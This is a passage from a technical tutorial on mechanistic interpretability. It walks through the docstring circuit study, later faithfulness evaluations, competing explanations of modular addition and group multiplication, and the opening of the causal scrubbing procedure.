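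### Parts that get the same input from both prompts

Patching cannot detect a part that has the same output on both prompts, like the parts that recognise a political leader in the Merkel and Biden example. This can hide whole steps of a circuit. For example, swapping the names throughout "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer changes from "Mary" to "John", but the repeated name is still the second name mentioned, so patching would miss a part that outputs only that position.

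The duplicate token and induction heads mostly pass on the position of the earlier copy, not the name. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where a different name repeated at the same position. The logit difference fell by less than 8% of the drop caused by patching the inhibition heads. When the outputs came from sentences that changed the position information, it fell by at least 88% of that drop. Someone who used only the swapped pair could easily conclude that these heads were irrelevant. Keeping the opening "When Mary and John" and changing only the second "John" to "Mary" also changes the right answer, but it moves the earlier copy to a different position, so patching can detect the heads.

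## A complete example: argument names in Python docstrings

In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) applied the whole procedure to one behaviour of a toy language model. The model has four layers of eight heads each and is the deepest attention-only model in Nanda's set. The study is short enough to follow from start to finish, and other researchers have since tested its circuit several times, most recently in 2026.

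### Choosing the task

The researchers looked through code for tokens that the four-layer model predicted much better than the three-layer one. The clearest example came from docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the top of a Python function. In one common style, each argument of the function gets a line that starts with ":param" and the argument's name, in the same order as in the function's definition. Here is an invented prompt in that style:

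```
def trip(self, host, table, window, month):
    """garden phone result
    :param host: river letter
    :param table: music corner
    :param
```

The next token should be "window". The study also used random words, so the model could get little help from common word pairs in its training text. On short prompts like this, the model predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

At least three algorithms would produce "window" here. To tell them apart, Heimersheim and Janiak added names to the definition. Suppose it becomes "(self, lake, score, host, table, window, month)" and the docstring stays the same:

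| Algorithm | Rule | Short definition | Longer definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring induction | Find the name on the previous docstring line, and predict the name after it in the definition | window | window |
| Line number | On the third docstring line, predict the third name in the definition | window | host |
| Inhibition | Ignore names that have already appeared twice, and predict the earliest one left | window | lake |

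On the longer prompts, only docstring induction gives the right answer. The model's accuracy fell to 56%, still well above the 17% expected from guessing among six names. The average logit difference, meaning the right name's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong names, was only 0.5.

Part of the drop may come from competition between algorithms. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure that the model uses both docstring induction and line numbers to some degree, although the line-number method seemed less robust. That method would favour "host" over "window" on the longer prompt. That prompt is also unusual, since a docstring would normally start with the first argument. In either case, the circuit they went on to describe accounts for only one of the model's methods, on prompts designed to isolate it, so it does not fully explain the original 75%. It also does not explain why the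 model predicts an argument name at all, because the logit difference only compares names.

### Three corruptions

Using 50 prompts, Heimersheim and Janiak copied activations from corrupted runs into clean runs and measured the change in the logit difference. For each of three corruptions, they patched the residual stream at every layer and position to see where the information travelled, then patched single heads to find which ones moved it.

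The first corruption replaced "window" in the definition with a random word. Before layer 3, the last layer, patching mattered only at the position of "window", and after layer 3 it mattered only at the final "param", where the model makes its prediction. Some head in layer 3 must therefore copy the name from one position to the other. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 had the largest effects. From the final "param", both attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to "window" as to the others. The researchers called them argument mover heads. Their modest preference for "window" fits the small average logit difference.

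The second corruption replaced "host" and "table" in the definition, to find out how these heads get the information about which name to favour. The model relied mostly on "table". Before layer 1, the important information was at the position of "table" itself. After layer 1, it was mostly at the comma that follows "table", and after layer 2 it was at "window". Head 1.4 made the first move and head 2.0 the second, and their attention patterns supported this. Both resemble previous token heads, but they attend to the last few tokens instead of only the last one. The position of "table" still contains the word in later layers, but patching that position has little effect once the rest of the circuit has stopped using it.

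The third corruption replaced the two names in the docstring. Changing "host" made no difference, so the model was again relying on "table". In layer 1, head 1.4 moved the information from "table" in the docstring directly to the final "param". This time the head worked as an induction head, attending from the current "param" to the token that followed the previous "param".

An induction head needs an earlier head to mark "table" as the token after "param". Patching did not reveal this earlier head because "param" was the same in every prompt, so the head's output did not change. The researchers replaced the second "param" in a separate experiment and also looked through the attention patterns in layer 0. Head 0.2 seemed to be the missing head, but they were less confident about it than about the others.

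Replacing "param" with "arg" had already misled the researchers once. Programmers use both words to label arguments, but head 0.2 treats certain tokens differently, and "param" is one of them. The replacement therefore changed the head's usual behaviour as well as the information the researchers wanted to trace. They later advised choosing replacements that the model treats in the same way as the original, and noted that it also treats "self" very differently from an ordinary argument name.

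### The circuit on one prompt

On the longer version of the invented prompt, the main steps are:

| Head | Reads from | Writes to | Information moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | The second "param" | "table" in the docstring | The previous token is "param" |
| 1.4 | "table" in the docstring | The final "param" | "table" |
| 1.4 | "table" in the definition | The comma after it | "table" |
| 2.0 | That comma | "window" in the definition | "table" came just before |
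| 3.0 and 3.6 | "window" in the definition | The final "param" | "window" |

By the start of layer 3, the final "param" and the "window" position both hold information about "table". The query from "param" therefore matches the key at "window", and the argument mover heads copy "window" to the output. This works like an ordinary induction head, but it needs extra steps because an ordinary induction head that matched "table" would attend to the next token and predict a comma.

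The longest chain in the table has three heads (1.4, 2.0 and an argument mover), so three layers should be enough for it. The three-layer attention-only model still failed at the task, and Nanda thought it might have had too little capacity or been trained on too little Python. Heimersheim and Janiak had found a good behaviour to study by comparing models of two depths, but they later found that three-layer models with GELU MLP layers could do the task, so it does not need a fourth layer.

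### Two jobs for head 1.4

To see what determines which job head 1.4 does, the researchers gave the model short prompts made of a start token, a chosen token, three random words and the chosen token again. From the last token, an induction head should attend to the first random word, and a previous token head to the third. When the chosen token was "param", head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. When it was a comma, most of the attention went to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", the head attended only to the start token, which usually means it is inactive.

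The current token only partly explains the head's behaviour. When an equals sign replaced the third random word, the head behaved like an induction head at a comma too. Heimersheim and Janiak suggested that this helps with default values, as in "size=None, files=", where a previous token head would pick up the value instead of the name.

Researchers later looked at what head 1.4 does on ordinary text. They sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data and collected about five million rows of attention, each showing how the head divided its attention from one position. They labelled a row only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. Attending to the previous few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity. Many rows fitted none of their categories, including about 87% of those from two kinds of indented new line. In many of these unlabelled rows, the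 head seemed to attend to an earlier new line with a bigger indent.

They then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours and forced the head to attend only to the start token at the relevant position:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct normally | Correct after the change | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 to 0.09 |
| Attending to a bigger indent | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 to 0.11 |
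| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 to 0.40 |

Making the same change at other positions had little effect. All three behaviours therefore matter to the model's predictions, at least on prompts written to show them. The researchers did not find out how the head switches between them. Their results mean that a name like "induction head", when it comes from a single task, may describe only a small part of what a head does. Larger models also have heads with several functions. In 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread described one that, among other things, helps work out the width of a line by counting characters.

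### Position from the causal mask

Head 1.4 also attends to the right docstring line. Both "host" and "table" come straight after a "param", so simple induction would give them equal attention, but the head attends much more to "table", which is on the more recent line. Position embeddings don't seem to explain this difference, because the head's attention hardly changed when Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the two names' position embeddings in its input.

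A model can also get position information from the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens. As in the list-counting circuit, a head that scores all tokens equally gives each one 1/n of its attention at position n, so the size of the share indicates the position. Head 0.4 works roughly this way. Its scores are nearly constant, apart from extra attention to the start token, whose share falls at later positions.

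The researchers tested whether head 1.4 uses this signal by swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at "host" and "table". Head 1.4 then preferred "host". This is strong evidence that it uses the signal, because if the position embeddings had been responsible, the first swap should have reversed the preference and this one should not have.

On this task, head 0.5 mainly transforms each token's embedding into a form that later heads use. Patching its output changed the logit difference by as much as 1.1. It looks like a duplicate token head, but when the researchers forced it to attend only to the current token, the logit difference fell by less than 0.1. Head 1.2 appears to make the model less likely to repeat "table" by reducing the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring. Its effect there was only about 0.12.

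### How much the eight heads explain

For the final test, Heimersheim and Janiak kept the eight heads described above (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) and replaced the outputs of the other 24 with values from other prompts. They then tried adding heads to the circuit and removing heads from the full model.

| Heads kept | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Chance | 17% |
| The eight heads | 42% |
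| The eight heads and 1.0 | 48% |
| The eight heads, 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All 32 heads | 56% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads recover 25 of the 39 percentage points between chance and the full model, or 64%. Heimersheim and Janiak were more cautious and said that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance. This is good evidence that these heads account for much of the model's performance. It is weaker evidence for the explanation of how they work, because the test kept every connection among the eight heads, at every position, so any other explanation that used the same heads would also have scored 42%.

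The eleven-head circuit's 58% matches the full model's accuracy partly because the circuit omits both helpful and harmful heads, so it does not show a complete recovery. Two of the omitted heads, 0.0 and 2.2, make the full model worse at this task. Without those two, the rest of the model reaches 72%, so the other 19 omitted heads seem to add something that the circuit lacks. The three added heads also improve the circuit's score without adding much to the explanation. Head 2.3, for example, attends to all the names in the definition and does not pick out the right one.

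### Testing the connections

Heimersheim and Janiak proposed specific connections between the heads but lacked the software to test them separately. Heimersheim later helped run these tests in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A connection here runs from one part of the model to the query, key or value of a later head, or to the output.

| Version | Connections | Mean logit difference |
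|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 |
| The proposed connections only | 37 | −1.6 |
| Connections chosen by an algorithm to raise the logit difference | 98 | 0.32 |

With only the proposed connections, the model usually gave a wrong name a much higher score than the right one. The explanation may still describe the main route correctly, but that route alone is not enough to produce the behaviour. The algorithm's version came much closer to the full model with fewer than a quarter of the connections in the eight-head version, so the missing contributions are not spread evenly over the whole model. The search also found where head 1.0 fits into the circuit, but it treated each head as a single unit at all positions, so it could not have discovered that head 1.4 does two jobs.

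The same paper explains that heads 0.2 and 0.4, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added by hand, don't matter on this set of prompts. Every prompt has the same layout, so the corrupted prompts have the same "param" tokens in the same positions as the clean ones. Replacing these heads' outputs therefore removes little that the circuit uses, and the 42% is no evidence for or against them. The evidence for head 0.4 comes from the swapped attention patterns.

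Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the circuit's score depends heavily on the test. When they replaced the values on individual connections outside the circuit, it scored significantly better with averages than with values from corrupted prompts. They suggest that the original researchers might have trusted their circuit more or less depending on which of these tests they used. Scores were also low when the heads could work only at the positions in the explanation, which suggests that important steps happen elsewhere in the prompt. The original write-up had left some of these positions unspecified. According to *Docstring official*, the software's documentation, the software's author filled them in from his own reading, and Heimersheim thought the positions for the connection-level version were reasonable.

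An average score can also hide prompts on which the circuit does very badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran the circuit on all million pairings of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and looked at the ten worst results. Seven used the same corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain it. Only the parts of the model outside the circuit received values from the corrupted prompt, so the name must have come from them. This suggests that some of those parts also carry argument names to the output, which the explanation leaves out. But the full model would not make this particular mistake on the clean prompt, because the test itself introduced "file".

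### The model's own mistakes

Since the model is often wrong on this task, a researcher can also check whether the circuit makes the same mistakes. Some evaluations omit this check. For example, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that the model was right 60–65% of the time, and tests circuits only on the prompts the model got right.

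Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, kept the errors. They ran the model on 10,000 docstring prompts and compared the scores of 14 possible names, one of them correct. The model chose a wrong name on 3,536 prompts. They then ran the eight heads alone and counted how often they chose exactly the same name as the full model:

| Replacement for the other heads | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
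|---|---|---|
| Average values | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Values from corrupted prompts | 47.2% | 38.9% |

With average values, the circuit reproduced little more than a third of the model's errors, even though its mean margin between the right name and the strongest alternative almost exactly matched the full model's. The smaller gap in the second row isn't an improvement, because it comes mainly from the circuit agreeing less with the model on prompts the model got right.

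One possible reason is that errors are close calls, which a small disturbance could change. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. With average values, agreement was still 72.9% on the right answers and 35.8% on the wrong ones. A larger circuit of 500 connections, found by an algorithm, reproduced 69.4% of the errors but only 65.6% of the right answers. This suggests that at least some of the causes of the errors lie outside the eight heads.

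The line-number algorithm is a plausible source of these errors, because Heimersheim and Janiak designed their prompts to make it fail. If it is the source, the model's wrong answer should often be the third name in the definition, which is "host" in the invented example. A researcher could check this by counting the wrong answers, without looking inside the model. If "host" were common, the next step would be to swap in a different third name and trace which heads carry it to the output.

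## Elaborate hypotheses for simple behaviours

On the short docstring prompts, three algorithms would have given the right answer, and only longer prompts could distinguish them. A researcher who stopped at the short prompts could have argued convincingly for any of the three. Nanda says he looks for failures because it is easy to explain a simple behaviour with a sophisticated hypothesis.

### More structure than the evidence requires

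A hypothesis is over-elaborate when a simpler one fits the same evidence. Suppose a small model completes "Monday, Tuesday," with "Wednesday". A table of common phrases could produce this answer, because "Tuesday, Wednesday" appears so often in text. It would be over-elaborate to hypothesise, from this completion alone, that the model places the days on a circle, works out the step from the first day to the second, and takes the same step again.

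The circle hypothesis is over-elaborate given the evidence so far, but it could still be true, and more evidence could justify it. It predicts that the model will continue "Monday, Wednesday," with "Friday", whereas the phrase table probably predicts "Thursday". If the model outputs "Thursday", the circle hypothesis is false, at least as a general account. If it outputs "Friday", that is evidence against the phrase table, but the model might have memorised the next day for each of the 42 ordered pairs of different days. The researcher would have to look inside the model to rule that out. If they found the circle there, and moving a day around it changed the answer as expected, the hypothesis would be true and no longer over-elaborate.

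Extra structure also makes a hypothesis less likely to be right. If an explanation consists of five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 33%. An explanation that needs only two of those claims has a 64% chance. If both explanations correctly predict the same answers on every prompt tried, the results support them equally, so the simpler one remains more likely.

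### Why these hypotheses survive

The worry behind Nanda's warning can be set out as an argument:

1. A narrow set of prompts fits many mechanisms.
2. Researchers tend to think first of the method a person would use.
3. Their later tests reuse the same prompts, or new ones from the same template.
4. The richer hypothesis therefore passes every test without ever competing against a simpler one.

Several theories can fit the same observations, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Interpretability researchers can rule out many mechanisms because they can read every weight and change any activation, as well as see the model's answers, but more than one mechanism may still fit. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) had full access to a small network and could run it on every possible input, yet they disagreed with an earlier team about how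 it worked. They also warned about underdetermination.

Researchers don't always start with the method a person would use. The idea that a network adds numbers using waves, which few people would guess, came from studying a trained network. For ordinary text, a human method is a reasonable first guess because people wrote the text. It becomes a problem when researchers never compare it with a cruder rule, such as GPT-2's rule of excluding whichever name appears twice.

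Reusing prompts also makes sense when a claim is only about one template. But researchers usually want an explanation to predict what the model will do on other kinds of prompts, and more prompts from the same template give little evidence about that.

Finally, the conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody else checks, but other researchers often do on popular tasks. The two longest disputes below began when a second team studied similar networks. A behaviour that only one team studies doesn't get this second check.

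### Counting minus signs

One researcher wanted a transformer that computes in sequence, with each step using the result of the previous one. A natural task is a chain of signs: a = +1, b = −a, c = −b, d = −c. Working through it gives b = −1, c = +1 and d = −1. But a model could also find d by counting the minus signs. There are three, an odd number, so d = −1. The model can count them all at once in a single layer, whereas working through the chain takes about one layer per step.

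The transformer learned the task quickly, but correct answers about the end of a chain are no evidence that it follows the chain, because counting all the minus signs gives the same answer. Asking for c would be more informative, since following the chain gives +1 and counting every minus sign gives −1. The assignments should also appear in a scrambled order, or the model could get c right by counting only the minus signs that come before c.

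The researcher instead changed the task to combining symmetries of a triangle, such as rotations and reflections. The result depends on their order, so counting no longer works. With six symmetries and six steps, the model could apply a 36-entry table repeatedly or memorise a single table of 6⁶ (46,656) entries.

Two eight-layer transformers that both learned this task worked differently. One was trained in the usual way, to predict every token. Its answer appeared too early for six successive steps to have taken place, and the intermediate results never appeared. The other was first trained only on the final answer. Its intermediate results appeared at later and later layers, and zeroing them at the layer where the next step needed them ruined its accuracy. Even this model seemed to look up one of the later results in a combined table.

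### Clock and pizza

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and others explained a small transformer trained on this task by saying that it places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. If k is a whole number and w = 2πk/p, the network represents a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b in the same way. It then multiplies coordinates to find the position of the sum:

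cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. Each possible answer c gets a logit proportional to cos w(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the correct answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the clock algorithm and trained similar transformers with p = 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention weights at a constant value, which removes a transformer's easiest way of multiplying two inputs. These networks also placed the numbers on circles and learned to add. Zhong and colleagues proposed that they average the two points instead of adding the angles. The average lies inside the circle, at

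cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This point lies on a line at half the angle of the sum, and the MLP layer doubles the angle. The researchers called this the pizza algorithm because the averages for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices. The logit becomes

logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The two algorithms rank the answers in the same order unless the first factor is zero, but they differ in how strongly they favour the right one. With p = 12 and k = 1, these pairs all add up to 8:

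| Pair | Clock logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, which gives no information about the sum. With p = 59, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. A constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three.

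In the constant-attention network, the correct answer's logit depended clearly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, but in an ordinary transformer it did not. The researchers then isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared both formulas with its logits. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like decent support for the clock formula.

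The clock algorithm is easier for a person to imagine, but it requires the network to multiply. The pizza algorithm is less intuitive but needs only averages and absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons (a ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero). Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step by listing the MLP's outputs for every input, but did not explain exactly how the neurons double the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points this out, then investigates how the neurons do it.

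McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later questioned whether there were ever two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), they describe both as versions of a method related to the Chinese remainder theorem. According to that theorem, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks' looser version, each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on it, and the right answer is the one that fits all the circles best.

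Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then compared hundreds of trained networks, and also examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. For each circle, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to the first-layer neurons. The points filled a disc, as they would if the network averages, rather than lying on the circle expected from the clock. The researchers conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

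The ordinary and constant-attention networks still differ in the logit patterns that Zhong and colleagues measured, so whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. But it now looks doubtful that the ordinary transformer has already added the angles before its MLP layer. That explanation had lasted more than two years, and the team that discovered the main alternative had accepted it for ordinary transformers.

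### Three accounts of group multiplication

A similar dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five items and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used representation theory, which describes permutations as matrices, to explain a network that combines two permutations. If ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a, then ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined permutation. They proposed that the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c is the right answer, ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

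The researchers had several kinds of evidence for their theory. Scores calculated from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of entries from the same matrices, and the researchers could extract the product from the neurons. Removing what they classed as noise under the theory did not hurt the network's performance and often improved it.

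Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network and noticed that most neurons received only a few distinct values across all the permutations. For example, a neuron might receive one value from every permutation that puts item 1 in position 5, and another from every permutation that puts it in position 4. Each of these sets of permutations is called a coset. A neuron adds the values it receives from the two inputs, and these cancel when the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset. If the neuron is active, the combined permutation is therefore not in that coset. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of item and position, are enough to identify any permutation without multiplying matrices.

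The team tested this by altering 128 trained networks:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' values | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% |

Reversing both signs should be harmless because values that cancelled before will still cancel. The last change, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, is the most informative. A ReLU neuron is inactive when its input is negative or zero, so it misses some cases in which the combined permutation is outside the coset. An absolute value fixes this, and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The representation account gives no reason to expect an improvement. Stander and colleagues also proved that a network using cosets could produce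 the logit pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had found, so the pattern was not evidence for matrix multiplication over cosets. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, thought both accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the ReLUs could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had said when a neuron's inputs should cancel, but many choices of weights satisfy that condition and still give wrong answers.

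In their own account, each group of neurons is built from a small set of vectors that the matrices rearrange among themselves. This explains why the neurons show both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. It also explains, as neither earlier account did, why networks learn one representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

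To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each into a mathematical proof that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. A better explanation should give a higher guarantee or take less work than running every input. Across 100 networks, the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%. The new account guaranteed 50.4% on average, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Its guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, many of which lacked the proposed structure.

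A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, since the proof may have used worst-case assumptions that were too strict. A more damaging result came from repeating the alterations on a network that could not be using cosets, where the effects went in the same direction. Stander's team had designed good tests for ruling out their hypothesis, but passing them supported it less than it had seemed to.

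The matrix multiplication explanation was more elaborate than the evidence required, because cosets could account for most of the same observations. But the coset explanation left out structure that the network needs. A researcher who chose it only because it was simpler would have improved on the original explanation but missed that structure.

### The smallest model that can do the task

The simpler hypothesis has to fit the evidence about the model under study, not just describe how some other model could do the task. In the symbolic indirect object task that Adhikari used, a sequence contains two names, then one of them again, then a marker, after which the model has to give the other name. A model with one attention head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads was always right.

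The first head adds roughly equal support for both names. The second mostly adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one. Writing x for the direction of the right name and y for that of the wrong one:

(x + y) + (x − y) = 2x

The wrong name cancels. This is only approximately what the heads do, since the second one also supports the right name directly.

GPT-2 small seems to take several more steps. Adhikari suggests that circuits in general-purpose models may be overly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. Even if they are, an explanation of GPT-2 would not be over-elaborate for describing that complexity. A two-head account of GPT-2 would also have to explain Wang and colleagues' path-patching results.

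The symbolic task is also much narrower. It uses six names in fixed positions, which allows only 60 sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The model was never tested on a new sequence, so its perfect score is no evidence that the method would work beyond those 60.

Accounts of even such a small circuit can differ. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and tested how the second head uses the first head's output by removing that output from the second head's queries, keys or values. The 2025 version of the paper emphasised queries and values, but the abstract of the published version, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), mainly emphasises queries and keys.

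### When the simple explanation is wrong

Training rewards good predictions, whether or not they come from a single method. If three crude rules each help on different inputs, the model can learn all three, and an explanation based on only one will be too simple. The docstring model seems to combine at least two methods, and stricter tests showed that even the standard two-step account of induction was too simple. Zhong and colleagues found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and suspected that others mixed clock and pizza. Only about a third of their successful one-layer transformers used circles throughout. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

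Arithmetic in large language models is a more extreme example. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, although they had expected either a general method, like the column arithmetic that children learn, or memorised answers. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another might respond when both numbers are odd. Many such neurons each add a little to the logit of the correct answer, 158, but no single neuron picks it out. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

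About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to answer correctly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one kind of heuristic. A match only required an overlap of more than 60% between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts that the heuristic covered. The researchers looked for the circuit using only sums that the model got right, with numbers that each fit in a single token. They therefore show that heuristics can account for these correct answers, but the model may use other methods on longer numbers.

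Newer work makes it less certain that these models lack a general algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the four models, uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions like "What month is six months after August?". The two findings may be compatible, because a neuron that responds to a range of answers could be either one crude rule among many or a working part of a base-10 procedure. McCracken and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025 about much smaller networks, where neurons that earlier teams had described differently turned out to fit one abstract method. Describing neurons one at a time can't settle the question, but it would help to test whether the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found also work on months and weekdays, and whether they have the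 same roles there.

A mechanism can also look messier than it is because the researcher describes it in unsuitable terms. Earlier work on modular multiplication reported that networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a network using waves designed for multiplication instead of addition. Multiplying two numbers then becomes adding their logarithms, which something like the clock can do.

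The simplicity of a hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to what a model is doing, though it is more useful for deciding what researchers can claim and what to test next. If a phrase table explains the results, the evidence doesn't yet support the claim that the model uses circles, even if it does.

### Safeguards

An n-gram baseline shows whether short-range word counts would make the same predictions as the model, in which case the behaviour may not need an elaborate explanation. For the weekday prompt, the researcher would count what follows "Tuesday," in the training text before considering a circular representation of the weekdays. The baseline won't detect other shortcuts, such as counting minus signs, because those can depend on the whole prompt.

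Writing down rival explanations helps researchers avoid counting a result as evidence for one hypothesis when its rivals predict the same result. The researcher should note what each rival predicts before running an experiment. The list can't include methods that nobody has thought of, and a list written before 2023 would probably have omitted the pizza algorithm for modular addition.

The list also makes it easier to find prompts on which the rival explanations disagree. Testing on these prompts reveals when an explanation has succeeded only because the original prompts were too easy. The best prompts are those for which each explanation predicts a different answer, as with the longer docstring prompts. If every explanation still fails some of the time, the model may be combining the methods they describe.

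Testing an explanation on new data can show that it fits only the examples used to find it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets. They simplified the second layer's attention by compressing its queries and keys to as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often differed from it, so a researcher relying on the simplified model would have underestimated the original. Another simplification, which let each position attend to only one token, would have led to a slight overestimate, because it did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

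Researchers should settle on an explanation before looking at the new data they will test it on, and that data should differ in kind from the data they used to form the explanation. One experimenter did this with a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. Some of the attention components that had seemed to carry out a step of the addition failed when tested on examples the experimenter had not yet used.

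New networks are useful for the same reason. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using, so a detail found in one network may be an accident. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, which is how they learned that their account covered only about half of them.

A random-network control can reveal that a method finds structure even in untrained networks. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on a network of the same shape with random weights, including any search for the best-looking head. Suppose a random head has a 5% chance of matching the expected pattern. In a model with 32 heads, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, if the heads are independent. A single matching head in the trained model would then be little evidence that training produced the pattern.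 This control is even more important for automated searches, since pruning can produce a circuit that solves a nonsense task.

Random weights are an easy control to pass, because almost any trained network has more structure than a random one. A harder control is a trained network that does the task but can't be using the proposed mechanism. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset tests on such a network.

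## Testing an explanation by replacing what it calls irrelevant

Stander and colleagues designed their tests specifically for the coset account. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* set out a general procedure for deriving a test from an explanation. Any explanation of a model implies that some differences between inputs are irrelevant to some of the model's parts. For example, if an induction head copies only the token it attends to, replacing the rest of the text should not affect what it copies. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

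### From an explanation to a test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and a measure of the behaviour, usually the average loss.
2. Draw the model as a graph of computations. Any drawing is allowed if it gives the same output on every input, so the researcher can, for example, split the residual stream into one term per head.
3. Draw the explanation as a smaller graph, in which each node computes a simple feature of the input.
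4. Match each node of the explanation to a part of the model. Any part left unmatched is irrelevant, according to the explanation.
5. Pick an input and work backwards from the output. Give each matched part its value from a random input on which the feature is the same, and each unmatched part its value from any random input.
6. Calculate the loss using the right answer for the original input. Repeat for many inputs and take the average.

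Here is a version of Redwood's own example. A model reads three numbers and has to answer yes if either of the first two is above 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. If the original input is (5, 6, 7), the replacements might be:

| Part | What the new input must share | New input |
|---|---|---|
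| D | At least one of the first two numbers is above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The first number is above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 9, 1) |
| B | The second number is not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (7, 2, 5) |
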